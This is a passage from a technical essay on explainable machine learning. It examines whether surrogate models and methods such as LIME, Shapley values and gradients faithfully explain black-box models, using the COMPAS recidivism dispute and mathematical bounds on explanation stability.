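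Suppose the reader also knows that the slope changes by at most 2 for each unit of x. Then f(1.5) must lie between 1.75 and 2.25, while f(−1) could be anything from −7 to 1. The gradient is then an explanation with a scope, precise near the case and vague far from it. A limit on the slope itself, rather than on how quickly it changes, would not be enough.

The result for Shapley values is more surprising, because they use f's outputs over much of the input space. But when computed with marginal draws, they depend only on f's overall average and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the case. A deep enough tree can fit any labels at other inputs, using branches narrow enough to exclude every input that shares a feature value with the case.

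Information can also come from a richer explanation. A developer could publish a radius r and a number δ along with the gradient, and guarantee that

‖E(f, x) − E(f, y)‖ ≤ δ · ‖x − y‖

for any two inputs x and y within r of the case, where E is the explanation. Günther and colleagues call this local stability, and prove that it makes gradients informative even when the reader knows only that f's slopes are limited. A rule with no exceptions is informative for trees of any depth, and so is a counterfactual that is provably the nearest one. Both guarantee f's label throughout a region. Practical software finds some nearby counterfactual and can't promise that it is the nearest.

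These results support stating a scope, but the scope must be a guarantee about f, not just a description of where the samples came from. Someone who can only query f can't give that guarantee. Günther and colleagues conclude that unless the developer vouches for simplicity or stability, current local explanations are unsuitable for audits, regulation and other high-risk uses.

That conclusion seems too strong, because the definition of "informative" is strict. Suppose a rule covers a tenth of all applicants and the model rejects 95% of that tenth. The rule counts as uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, because the exceptions could lie anywhere. Yet an applicant covered by the rule learns something about how the model treats people in the same position. The definition excludes this because it depends on the function that best matches the random labels after the points are drawn, not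 on what happens to a typical case.

Günther and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is also all-or-nothing. Straight lines have no curvature, while the class of all differentiable functions sets no limit on it. The researchers leave open how much curvature a model can have before its gradients stop being useful in practice, which is what an auditor would most want to know.

### Surrogates as idealisations

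Even within its scope, a surrogate is usually false, because it computes its answer differently from f and sometimes gives a different answer. This is why the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that such explanations must be wrong somewhere. But scientists often explain things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that the particles of a gas don't interact, but it still helps explain why a balloon swells as it rises.

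Philosophers call such deliberate distortions idealisations. Fleisher (2022) argues that LIME and similar methods idealise black boxes in the same way and for the same three reasons, an argument Sullivan (2024) takes up in *SIDEs*. A linear formula is simple enough to grasp. It gives some features a coefficient of 0, which marks them as making no important difference to this prediction. It also stays close to one case, which brings out a single causal pattern among the many in the model, such as how small changes in income affect a loan decision. If this is right, a surrogate can give real understanding without perfect fidelity and without sharing f's algorithm.

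Fleisher treats these three marks as evidence, because a worthless model can be simple too, and expects a good surrogate to predict well besides. These criteria don't settle how to recognise an idealisation that misleads. Sullivan starts with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the cut-off was later dropped.

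The gas law and the nitrogen model both contain falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't be what makes a model faulty. Sullivan applies a standard from the philosopher Michael Strevens, under which a model may distort only what makes no difference to the thing it explains. Physicists can check this for a gas at low pressure by adding terms for the interactions between particles, which contribute almost nothing. At high pressure the terms matter, and physicists use another law. In the Dutch case, the distance that road nitrogen travels plainly affects how much blame belongs to roads.

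Fleisher's looser standard lets a model leave out things that make a difference if this brings out a pattern that people care about. For instance, biologists who explain why vampire bats share food may treat the population as infinite and its reproduction as asexual. Sullivan accepts that there are kinds of idealisation other than Strevens's, but she finds that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations fail his standard.

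### Both standards applied to one LIME output

Return to the lender whose score is f = 10a + 20b + 30ab, where a stands for a steady income and b for savings. Suppose that the lender approves scores of 15 or more, and that LIME gives equal weight to the four possible copies of an applicant who has both. The fitted surrogate is

g = −7.5 + 25a + 35b

and LIME reports 25 for income and 35 for savings. Its R-squared on the four copies is 0.89.

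The surrogate is a reasonably good idealisation by Fleisher's criteria. It replaces a formula containing an interaction with two numbers, isolates what happens when this applicant loses a feature, and predicts f's scores fairly well. It flags neither feature as irrelevant because both matter.

Sullivan's framework begins with the purpose of the explanation. If the applicant asks which feature counted for more, the surrogate can safely leave out the term 30ab, because savings count for more with or without it. But if the applicant asks whether the loan would still be approved without the savings, leaving out the term changes the answer. The surrogate predicts a score of 17.5, which means approval, while f gives 10, which means rejection. The same two numbers that are correct for the first question are therefore deceptive for the second.

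An explanation can deceive without anyone intending it to. In *When Explanations Deceive*, Tekkesinoglu (2026) attributes deceptive explanations to technical limits, human biases and organisational priorities as well as to malice.

The more demanding standard seems better for decisions like this, and it is also practical. One query, for an applicant with an income and no savings, would have exposed the error. With many features there are too many combinations to try, but the explainer can still test the few changes the applicant asks about. Sullivan's framework also covers how an explanation is presented to its users, and here a bar chart of 25 and 35 would need a caption telling the applicant that it can be used to compare the two features but not to predict the lender's decision.

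## The case against treating surrogates as explanations

Stating a surrogate's scope protects readers only if they know where the surrogate goes wrong and what they may conclude where it doesn't. Some researchers doubt that readers ever know this, and oppose using surrogates to explain decisions about parole or medical treatment. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that if a surrogate matches the black box perfectly, people can read the surrogate and no longer need the black box. An imperfect surrogate misdescribes the black box for some inputs; for example, one that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Users can't tell which explanations are wrong, so she concludes that they can't trust any of them, or the black box either.

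She adds that a surrogate can match a model's outputs for the wrong reasons. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Both features correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a fairly accurate surrogate could contain the rule that someone will be arrested "because they are black". A judge who read that rule would wrongly believe that the model uses race.

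Her alternative is to build a readable model, such as a short list of rules, from the start and use it to make the decisions. The model is then its own explanation, and there is one model to check for faults instead of two.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that the reasons in a surrogate need not be the reasons behind a medical AI's diagnosis, or have any causal connection with that diagnosis. A doctor who reads these reasons gains what the paper calls "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better. Changing a few pixels in a scan may produce a very different explanation that even experts can't justify. People also tend to fit explanations into stories that match what they already believe, and a simple explanation can make them overconfident.

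Babic and colleagues, however, give different practical advice from Rudin. Where a black box is more accurate, they would keep it, drop the demand for an explanation and rely on well-designed clinical trials. Doctors already prescribe approved drugs without knowing much about the trials behind them.

### COMPAS and race

People have drawn opposite conclusions from models fitted to the same black box. The best-known example is COMPAS, the reoffending score that Tan and colleagues also modelled. Courts and parole boards in the United States use it widely, and its owner, Northpointe (now equivant), has kept the formula secret. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014.

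ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants. The regression models the log-odds of a medium or high COMPAS score, as opposed to a low one, as a weighted sum of features. The sum starts at −1.526 and adds 0.477 if the defendant is black, 0.269 for each prior offence and 1.308 if the defendant is under 25, among other terms.

For a white man aged between 25 and 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not go on to reoffend, the log-odds are −1.526, a probability of 17.9%. For a black man who is otherwise the same, they are −1.049, or 25.9%. The second probability is 45% higher than the first, which is the figure ProPublica published, but it holds only for this kind of defendant. With five prior offences, the same coefficients give probabilities of 45% and 57%, an increase of about a quarter.

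ProPublica's description of its method presents race as a predictor of higher scores. Its news story made the stronger claim that the test had "isolated the effect of race", which sounds as if COMPAS adds points for being black. The regression can't support that reading, because one of its features is whether the defendant reoffended over the next two years, which nobody could have known when the score was calculated.

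Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that ProPublica also got the effect of age wrong. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the violence score as a weighted sum in which age has a single negative weight, so each extra year should lower the score by the same amount. To check this, they looked for people whose score ought to reflect age alone, those with no earlier record who were first arrested at their current age. Such people should have the lowest score for their age and so form the lower edge of a plot of scores against age. The edge turned out to be curved. For the general score, the 2018 preprint of the paper describes the edge with three straight pieces:

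| Age | Change in raw score per year |
|---|---|
| Up to about 33 | −0.056 |
| About 33 to 50 | −0.032 |
| Over 50 | −0.021 |

ProPublica sorted people into three age bands, so the preprint was wrong to criticise it for assuming a straight-line effect of age. The published version says only that ProPublica assumed "a specific form for age". But the bands cause a similar problem. The median age at assessment was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Both ages fall in the middle band, so ProPublica's regression treats them as equal, while on the curve a 27-year-old scores about 0.34 raw points more than a 33-year-old. The regression can't attribute this difference to age and may attribute it to race instead.

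Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from every score and trained four kinds of model to predict what was left, once with race as a feature and once without. Adding race reduced the typical error only slightly. For the general score, the error fell from 0.572 to 0.562 with a linear model and from 0.520 to 0.506 with boosted trees. Every model that used race therefore had a nearly as faithful counterpart that did not. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, after accounting for age and criminal history.

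This conclusion is less secure than the age curve. Including race lowered the error in all eight comparisons (four kinds of model, two scores), and even a small fall in error can correspond to a noticeable gap between groups. If the defendants formed two groups of equal size, a gap of d points between them would account for at most d²/4 of the squared error. The linear model's squared error fell by 0.011, which would imply a gap of at least 0.2 points. Among young adults, an age difference of almost four years has the same effect on the score as a 0.2-point gap.

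Rudin and colleagues also lacked most of the inputs:

| Questions in COMPAS | Items they had | Score that uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violence |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violence |
| Vocation and education | 0 of 12 | Both |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General |

Apart from the defendants' ages, the available data covered only 4 of the 26 items behind COMPAS's general score. The missing items include how hard a person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. If the answers to these items differ by race, a fitted model can use race as a stand-in for them, whether or not COMPAS itself uses race.

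Rudin and colleagues make this same criticism of ProPublica and of Tan and colleagues, who worked with a similarly limited set of features. They say their own method avoids the problem if three assumptions hold: the score is a sum of separate terms, nothing except the two age variables lowers it, and at almost every age someone has the lowest possible value on everything else. They concede that they can't verify these assumptions, which in any case apply only to the age curve. Their result about race comes from comparing models fitted without most of the inputs, so it too rests on an approximation.

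*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) discusses Northpointe's reply, which gave Rudin and colleagues a partial check on their analysis. The company called the published formula informal and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope, which fits a curved effect of age. It also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link with criminal history than the weak one in their original analysis.

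The dispute doesn't show that COMPAS treats the two groups alike. ProPublica also reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. This finding compares scores with outcomes, so it needs no surrogate. Rudin and colleagues reply that predicting arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else also produces a gap of about 10 percentage points. That explains how such a gap can arise without race as an input, but COMPAS's errors still differ between the groups.

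### If the copy is perfect

The claim that a perfect surrogate makes the black box unnecessary treats understanding a model and replacing it as one task. Zhou separated them in 2004, in an argument that Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent*, restates. With y(x) as the true answer for input x, and the loss ℓ averaged over inputs, the two measures are:

fidelity = 1 − E[ ℓ(g(x), f(x)) ]

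accuracy = 1 − E[ ℓ(g(x), y(x)) ]

As with the five loan applicants, the two conflict only where f is wrong. There, moving g's answer towards f's raises fidelity and lowers accuracy, and moving it towards the truth does the reverse. With yes-or-no answers, g must match exactly one of the two on every input that f gets wrong. If f's error rate is e, it follows that

fidelity + accuracy ≤ 2 − e

If a black box is wrong 10% of the time, a surrogate with perfect fidelity has 90% accuracy, and one with perfect accuracy has 90% fidelity.

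Zhou advises people who extract rules from a network to maximise accuracy if they want to replace the network and fidelity if they want to understand it, and to ignore the other measure. When the aim is understanding, a surrogate that outperforms the network is a bad result because it can hide the network's limitations. By this standard, Dong and colleagues' copy of LeNet was a worse explanation because it was slightly more accurate than the original. Bewley finds that researchers who build surrogates for agents (systems that act in a changing environment) often train the surrogates for one aim and test them for another.

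A perfect copy of a discriminatory lending model discriminates too. An auditor who obtained a readable copy would know exactly how the lender decides, and would probably advise against using either model. The copy would also be the best available account of the decisions the lender had already made. Rudin is right that the lender would then have no performance reason to prefer the unreadable model. But anyone who fits a surrogate hopes for this result, so it's hard to count it as an objection to surrogates.

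Rudin's reasoning assumes that the explanation and the copy are the same thing, as they are with a short decision tree. The claim therefore doesn't apply to proxy models. Replacing f with an equally opaque g would be no improvement, even if their outputs never differed, and a lender couldn't use a list of Shapley values computed from g in place of f.

When a decision tree copies a black box imperfectly, there can be a good reason to keep the black box. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a forum post, discusses a technique by Wu and others that trains a neural network to stay close to what a small decision tree can express. According to the post, these networks predict much better than simple trees trained on the same task. That answers a reader who asks in the comments why anyone would bother with the network if the tree is readable.

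### If the copy is imperfect

Another question in those comments is what to do when something goes wrong in the 10% to 15% of cases where the tree and the network disagree. For decisions already made, these cases are easy to find, because anyone explaining a decision has f's output and can compute g's. If the two differ, they can withhold the explanation. With 90% fidelity, one person in ten gets no explanation, but nobody gets an explanation of an answer the black box didn't give.

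It is harder to answer a hypothetical question, such as whether the lender would approve an applicant's loan if she had more savings. One query to f would settle it, but outsiders often can't send one and have to rely on the surrogate g. An overall fidelity of 90% is then little help, because the errors may be concentrated in one group of applicants. Suppose an auditor has f's answers for 1,000 past applicants. Of the 800 with a steady income, the surrogate disagrees with f on 16, or 2%. Of the 200 without one, it disagrees on 84, or 42%. The auditor can therefore report that the surrogate is a good guide for the first group and not much better than a coin toss for the second.

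Measuring disagreement rates by region takes relatively few cases. If n randomly chosen cases from a region contain no disagreement, the true rate there is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 cases without disagreement are enough to claim a rate below 1%. Twenty regions would take 6,000 cases, far fewer than a guarantee for every input can require. Bewley likewise suggests measuring fidelity on the situations that matter for the question and stating where the approximation is uncertain.

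Error rates by region therefore answer much of the objection. They don't show "for certain" whether an explanation is correct, as Rudin wants, because a 2% error rate still leaves some applicants with a wrong answer. Few sources of evidence could meet that standard, and courts and hospitals routinely use tests with known error rates. But the rates hold only for cases like those in the sample, and for a rare combination of features there may be too few cases to measure a rate.

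A more serious limit is that these rates measure only outputs, not the reasons for them. In the COMPAS reanalysis, models with and without race had almost the same error, and a finer breakdown might not have distinguished them either. The objection from mechanism therefore remains, since a copy can match the outputs and still compute them differently. Defending surrogates as useful idealisations doesn't answer this objection, because an idealisation must not distort what the reader is asking about.

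Rudin proposes calling these models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. This would have prevented much of the confusion about COMPAS. In ProPublica's regression, black defendants tended to get higher scores than white defendants in the same age band with the same number of prior offences. That summary is correct whatever COMPAS computes, but the regression can't settle whether COMPAS uses race.

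A summary can still help someone understand a model. Babic and colleagues accept that researchers may use surrogates to generate hypotheses, which they then test. Rudin herself gives an example where this could have worked. A neural network that read chest X-rays was relying on the word "portable" printed on them, which identified the type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's body. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed the fault. The charge of ersatz understanding is therefore strongest against explanations given to doctors and patients as finished answers, with no way to test them.

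### Where a readable model performs as well

The objection still largely holds when a readable model could make the same decisions equally well, because a surrogate then adds an avoidable risk of error. Rudin's main example is a rule list that a program called CORELS learned from the Broward County data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On these data, its rates of true and false positives and negatives are similar to those of COMPAS.

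It is less clear whether readable models always predict as well as opaque ones. When Rudin and colleagues predicted reoffending without using race, logistic regression, which is readable, was wrong in 33.0% of cases, compared with 31.2% for boosted trees and 29.8% for a support vector machine, which are both opaque. For violent reoffending, all the methods were wrong in about 16% of cases. The readable model was therefore about as accurate on one task and up to 3.2 percentage points less accurate on the other. Garrett and Rudin (2024) make a stronger claim, that black boxes do predictably worse in criminal justice because the data contain so many errors. These figures don't support that claim, but they also give little reason to pay for a secret score. ProPublica's figures imply that COMPAS was wrong in about 35% of cases, if medium and high scores are counted as predictions of reoffending.

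A short rule is also easier to check. Rudin calculates that if 1% of the entries on a form with more than 130 questions are wrong, over half the forms will contain a mistake. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objects that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26. At the same error rate, about 23% of people would have at least one wrong input to their score, compared with 3% for a rule with three inputs.

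Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after an error on his COMPAS form. Rudin and colleagues report that he couldn't get the decision changed because he had no way to show that the error had affected his score. A surrogate would have let him estimate the effect, but the parole board could have dismissed the estimate. If the formula had been published, he could have recalculated the score. The obstacle in his case was the formula's secrecy rather than its complexity. Rudin believes, based on Northpointe's documentation, that COMPAS would be readable if the company released it.

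She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to defend because it would produce the evidence that the stronger one depends on. Nobody can know whether a readable model performs as well until someone tries to build one, and a company that profits from a secret formula has little reason to try.

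Rudin says she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box, though her examples come mostly from criminal justice, energy, finance and health records, where the features already have clear meanings. Babic and colleagues expect a real loss of accuracy from using readable models on images and genetic data, and would accept an opaque model if it detected irregular heartbeats more reliably. But they would use a readable model to decide which patients get scarce dialysis machines, even if it were less accurate, because patients are owed a procedure whose reasons are known in advance.

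## Whether similar outputs guarantee similar explanations

Outsiders who can neither open nor replace a black box f have to work with a copy g. The argument for explaining g in place of f depends on two premises about the explanation method. Premise 4 is that models with the same outputs get the same explanation, and premise 5 is that models with nearly the same outputs get nearly the same explanation. Both are mathematical claims, so we can check them for each method without training any models. Shapley values satisfy both, but several other popular methods fail premise 5.

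### A bound for Shapley values

Suppose that f and g never differ by more than e on any input. Shapley values are built from v(S), the model's average output when only the features in S are known. If we fill in the unknown features in the same way for both models, then v_f(S) and v_g(S) are averages of outputs that differ by at most e, so the averages differ by at most e too. The score of feature i is a weighted average of the contributions v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which gives

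φᵢ(f) − φᵢ(g) = Σ w(S) · ( [v_f(S ∪ {i}) − v_g(S ∪ {i})] − [v_f(S) − v_g(S)] )

where the weights w(S) add up to 1. Each square bracket lies between −e and e, so the difference between them is at most 2e, and so is the weighted average. No feature's score can therefore differ by more than 2e. If e is zero, the scores are identical, which is premise 4.

The functions f = 10a and g = 8a + 1, where a is either 0 or 1, reach this limit. Their outputs differ by 1 for both values of a. With a baseline of 0, the feature's score is 10 in f and 8 in g.

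The gap between two features' scores, φᵢ − φⱼ, is also off by at most 2e, rather than 4e, because it is itself a weighted average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) over the groups S that contain neither feature. If e is 0.05 and two features score 0.20 and 0.08 in the copy, the scores are more than 0.10 apart, so the features must have the same order in the original.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved a bound for all d features together:

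‖φ(f) − φ(g)‖ ≤ 2√d · e

The left-hand side is the distance between the two lists of scores. To calculate it, we square the difference between each feature's two scores, add up the squares and take the square root. The same bound holds for Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, and for Banzhaf values, which resemble Shapley values but give every group of features equal weight. Lin and colleagues infer from this that accurate distillation should leave these explanations nearly unchanged.

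With 10 features and a largest gap of 0.05, the distance is at most 2 × √10 × 0.05, or about 0.32. This is a weak guarantee if the outputs are probabilities. Suppose that a prediction is 0.3 above the average and that the 10 features share the credit equally, with 0.03 each. The list of scores then has a length of only 0.095, less than a third of the maximum distance. So the theorem doesn't rule out a quite different explanation from a copy whose output is always within five percentage points of the model's.

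Real differences are probably much smaller. Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative because the bounds depend on properties of the models over the whole input space, and suggest that bounds for a limited region could be tighter. The factor of √d is also pessimistic for Shapley values, because it allows for every feature being off by 2e at once. For one feature to be off by 2e, f − g has to equal e whenever that feature is present and −e whenever it is absent (or the reverse), and then the scores of all the other features are exactly right.

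With baseline removal, the explanation of a single case uses only the 2^d inputs made by keeping some of the d features and resetting the others, which is 1,024 inputs for 10 features. An auditor could query f on all of them to find the largest gap between f and the copy that matters for this case, but the same queries would give the exact Shapley values of f, so the auditor would no longer need the copy.

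### Explanations that can change without limit

A gradient explanation satisfies premise 4, because a function's slope depends only on its outputs, but it fails premise 5. To see this, take any smooth model f with one input and let

g(x) = f(x) + e · sin(x / e²)

The sine never exceeds 1 in size, so the outputs of f and g differ by at most e. The slope of the added term is cos(x / e²) / e, which is 1/e at x = 0. If e is 0.01, the two models agree to within 0.01 everywhere, but their slopes at zero differ by 100. Making the copy's outputs more accurate doesn't guarantee that its slopes will be closer. If e is 0.001, the slopes could differ by 1,000.

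The added wave is low but extremely steep, and it repeats every 0.0006 units of x. A limit on curvature would rule it out. If the slopes of f and g each change by at most K per unit of x, a classical inequality implies that the slopes differ by at most 2√(eK), which is about 0.28 when e is 0.01 and K is 2. But someone who can only query f can't establish such a limit. Günther and colleagues found the same difficulty when they asked whether gradients are informative.

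This is a serious problem for Dong and colleagues' universal interpreter. The coefficients they report for an input are the gradient of their copy at that input. The copy is a ReLU network, whose slope jumps from one linear piece to the next, so its curvature has no limit either. Even if the copy's outputs had been within a tiny δ of LeNet's on every possible image, its coefficients could have been very different from LeNet's own slopes.

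Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along the path from a baseline to the case, but this does not always help. Suppose f and g differ by e · sin((a − b) / e²), and we explain the case a = b = 1 from a baseline of 0. The two features stay equal along the whole path, so the sine is always at its steepest. Between f and g, the credit for a changes by 1/e and the credit for b by −1/e.

Averaging slopes over random noise, as SmoothGrad does, works better. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the model's and the copy's average slopes for any feature can differ by at most about 0.8 · e/σ. With an e of 0.01 and a σ of 0.1, the limit is 0.08, whereas the plain gradients differed by 100. The same limit applies to C-LIME because it converges to the same answer as SmoothGrad. An auditor who wants slopes from a copy should therefore average them using a σ much larger than the copy's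 likely errors.

LIME's feature selection can also break continuity. Suppose f = 0.50a + 0.49b and g = 0.49a + 0.50b, where a and b are each 0 or 1. The outputs differ by at most 0.01, but if the user asks for the single most important feature, LIME returns a for f and b for g. Decision trees have the same weakness, since a small change in the outputs can change which test is chosen at the top of the tree, and therefore everything below it. This may partly explain why Bastani and colleagues' extracted trees differed at a third of matching nodes even when both came from the same black box.

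### What an average measure of fidelity guarantees

The 2e bound needs the largest gap on any input. Auditors usually report R-squared or the share of matching labels, which are averages.

A copy can have an almost perfect R-squared and still differ greatly from the model on an individual case. Suppose a lender's model gives a score of 60 to half of 1,000 past applicants and 0 to the other half. A copy matches the model on 999 of them but gives 0 instead of 60 to one applicant with an unusual postcode. The squared error is 60², or 3,600, and the total squared variation of the scores around their mean of 30 is 1,000 × 30², or 900,000. R-squared is therefore 1 − 3,600/900,000, or 0.996, although the copy's error for that applicant is as large as the entire range of scores.

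That applicant's explanation must be badly wrong. Shapley values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so the totals for the two models differ by about 60 points. If there are three features, at least one score is off by about 20 points or more. The auditor would notice this error by comparing the two outputs. They would be less likely to notice a copy that matches f on the applicant but not on the inputs created by removing features, because they may never have queried f on those inputs.

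A good average does guarantee something about the average explanation, if we remove features by conditional draws. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, proved that

√( average of ‖φ(f) − φ(g)‖² ) ≤ √( average of (f − g)² )

where both averages run over the distribution of the data. The typical distance between the two lists of Shapley values is thus no larger than the typical gap between the outputs, whatever the number of features. In the lender's case, the right-hand side is √3.6, or about 1.9 points. It follows that no more than 3.6% of applicants can have lists that are over 10 points apart, since a larger share would push the average too high. R-squared gives the same limit directly, because the right-hand side is always the standard deviation of f's outputs times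 √(1 − R²).

This makes R-squared more useful than the single bad case suggests. An auditor can rely on the average to learn which features generally matter to a lender's decisions, but an applicant can't rely on it to understand their own rejection, because they may be among the few for whom the copy is wrong.

With marginal draws, even the average guarantee fails. Suppose that 10% of applicants earn over £100,000, 10% have no bank account, and nobody belongs to both groups. A copy matches f for every applicant but would give one point more than f to a high earner without a bank account. Its R-squared is 1, since no such applicant exists. But marginal draws ignore the link between the features, so a tenth of the draws for a high earner produce this combination, which makes v({income}) 0.1 too high. The score for income is then 0.05 too high and the score for the bank account 0.05 too low.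 If the extra were 1,000 points, both scores would be off by 50, and R-squared would still be 1.

Miroshnikov and colleagues show that the errors can also grow without limit even when every combination of values sometimes occurs. This happens if some pairs of values are common separately but become rarer and rarer together. The researchers worked at Discover Financial Services, an American lender, and US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected. Lenders also retrain their models regularly. If two versions of a model make nearly the same decisions but get very different marginal explanations, the lender may give applicants different reasons even though it hasn't changed how it treats people like them.

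### Models that agree only on realistic inputs

Most copies match the original, at best, on inputs that resemble the data. Lin and colleagues analyse this situation by asking how often the method fills in the missing features in a way that produces a realistic input. Call that share q, and suppose that both models' outputs lie between −B and B. Then for any group of known features S,

|v_f(S) − v_g(S)| ≤ q · (largest gap on realistic inputs) + (1 − q) · 2B

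The second term covers the unrealistic inputs, where the models may disagree completely. If the largest realistic gap is 0.01, B is 1 and q is 0.7, the limit is 0.007 + 0.6, or about 0.61. A copy that is accurate to within 0.01 on all realistic inputs therefore guarantees almost nothing about how similar the explanations are.

Conditional draws produce only realistic inputs, so q is 1 and the limit falls to 0.01. The bound of 2√d · e then holds when e is the largest gap on realistic inputs alone. Baselines and marginal draws don't guarantee that q is 1, so for them e has to be the largest gap on any input.

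Premise 4 can be split in the same way. Lin and colleagues distinguish two versions of the property it describes, implementation invariance. The weak version requires two models to get the same explanation if they agree on every possible input, while the strong version requires this even if they agree only on every realistic input. Every method that works by removing features satisfies the weak version, but of the usual ways to remove them, only conditional draws guarantee the strong one.

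Two features that are always equal show what is at stake. Suppose that a lender records each applicant's income status twice, once from the employer (a) and once from the tax office (b), and that the two records always match. Half of the applicants have 1 in both and half have 0 in both. The model f reads only the first record, so f = a, and the copy g reads only the second, so g = b. No applicant will ever get different outputs from the two models. For an applicant with a = b = 1, the Shapley values are:

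| How features are removed | f = a: credit to a, b | g = b: credit to a, b |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Marginal draws | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| Conditional draws | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

With a baseline, the two explanations are opposites. If we know only that b is 1, the baseline method sets a to 0 and f returns 0, so b gets no credit in f. Conditional draws set a to 1 when b is 1, so f returns 1. Knowing either record then has the same effect on the output, so the two records split the credit equally in both models.

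Lin and colleagues ran a version of this example with four features, the first two identical. They compared two logistic regressions, one with the coefficients 5, 0, 3 and 1 and the other with 0, 5, 3 and 1. The two models' Shapley values were almost the same with conditional draws, but could differ greatly with baselines or marginal draws. Weakening the correlation between the first two features reduced the advantage of conditional draws, because the two models' outputs began to differ on realistic inputs too.

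Marginal draws can also go wrong when the features are only nearly equal. In an example from Miroshnikov and colleagues, a and b are two measurements of the same quantity, each with its own small error, and c is an unrelated feature. All three have a mean of 0. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, the outputs of the models a + b + c and 2a + c typically differ by about 0.014. When a and b are both about 1, marginal draws give b a score of about 1 in the first model and exactly 0 in the second, while conditional draws give it about 1 in both.

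Conditional draws achieve this agreement but hide which feature the model uses, as any strongly invariant method must. The models f = a and g = b give the same output on every realistic input, so such a method must explain them identically, and the explanations can't show which record either model uses. A lender that plans to stop collecting the tax office's records needs to know whether its model depends on them. An auditor who can send f an applicant with a = 1 and b = 0 can find out with that one query, even though no such applicant exists.

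Conditional draws are also less stable when the applicant changes instead of the model. With baselines and marginal draws, a small change in the applicant's features changes v(S) by at most L times the size of the change, where L is the steepest slope of f. With conditional draws, the factor is L + 2BM, where M measures how quickly the likely values of the unknown features change with the known ones. When features are closely linked, M can be large, so two nearly identical applicants may get noticeably different explanations.

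The theorems also assume that we know the conditional distribution exactly. Draws from a poor estimate include unrealistic inputs, which brings back the second term of the bound. Someone who wants to mislead an auditor can exploit the difference between a model's behaviour on realistic and unrealistic inputs. For the equal records, baselines and marginal draws show more accurately which inputs f uses, but only if we query f itself. If we query a copy checked only on past applicants, they may show only how the copy happens to behave where there is no data.

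### Correcting the copy's explanation

People who can still query f don't have to accept the copy's explanation as it stands. The formula for Shapley values only adds, subtracts and multiplies by fixed weights, so the values of a sum of two models are the sums of their values. Since f = g + (f − g), it follows that

φᵢ(f) = φᵢ(g) + φᵢ(f − g)

The first term is the explanation of the copy, and the second is the explanation of the residual, the part of f that the copy gets wrong. If we can estimate the second term, adding it to the first gives an explanation of f however poor the copy is, so we no longer need Premise 5.

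The lender's formula f = 10a + 20b + 30ab and its surrogate g = 60b give the same output for every applicant in the data, but their Shapley values differ. For an applicant with both features, using a baseline of 0, the surrogate's values are 0 for income and 60 for savings, while the correct values for f are 25 and 35. The residual, f − g = 10a − 40b + 30ab, equals 10 for an applicant with only an income, −40 for one with only savings, and 0 for everyone else. Its Shapley values are 25 for income and −25 for savings, and adding them to the surrogate's values gives those of f.

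The residual is zero for every real applicant, so the correction depends entirely on two queries about invented applicants. Auditors who have only a table of past cases, as in Distill-and-Compare, could not make those queries.

With many features, nobody can query all 2^d groups, so the residual's explanation has to come from a sample. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, turned this idea into a practical method. For each case, they query f with m random groups of features present and train a surrogate g to predict the output v(S) from the group S. The surrogate therefore covers a single case, as in LIME, but it can be a set of decision trees, whose Shapley values a program can compute exactly and quickly. The estimate is

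φᵢ(g) + (1/m) Σ [ v(S) − g(S) ] · cᵢ(S) / D(S)

Here D(S) is the probability of drawing the group S, and cᵢ(S) is the weight of v(S) in the Shapley formula, positive if S contains feature i and negative if it doesn't. Every query contributes to every feature's score. The second term's random error depends on the size of the residuals, so if the surrogate fits well, both the correction and its random error are small.

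A flexible surrogate fits its training queries too closely, so its residuals on them are too small, and a correction based on those same queries is too small as well. Witter and colleagues avoid this by cross-fitting. They split the queries into 10 parts, train a surrogate on nine, correct it with the tenth, repeat this so that each part is held out once, and average the results. The estimates are then unbiased, meaning their errors average out to zero over repeated runs. Without cross-fitting, the tree version ran 2.6 to 9.9 times faster, but its error was typically 1.8 times as large.

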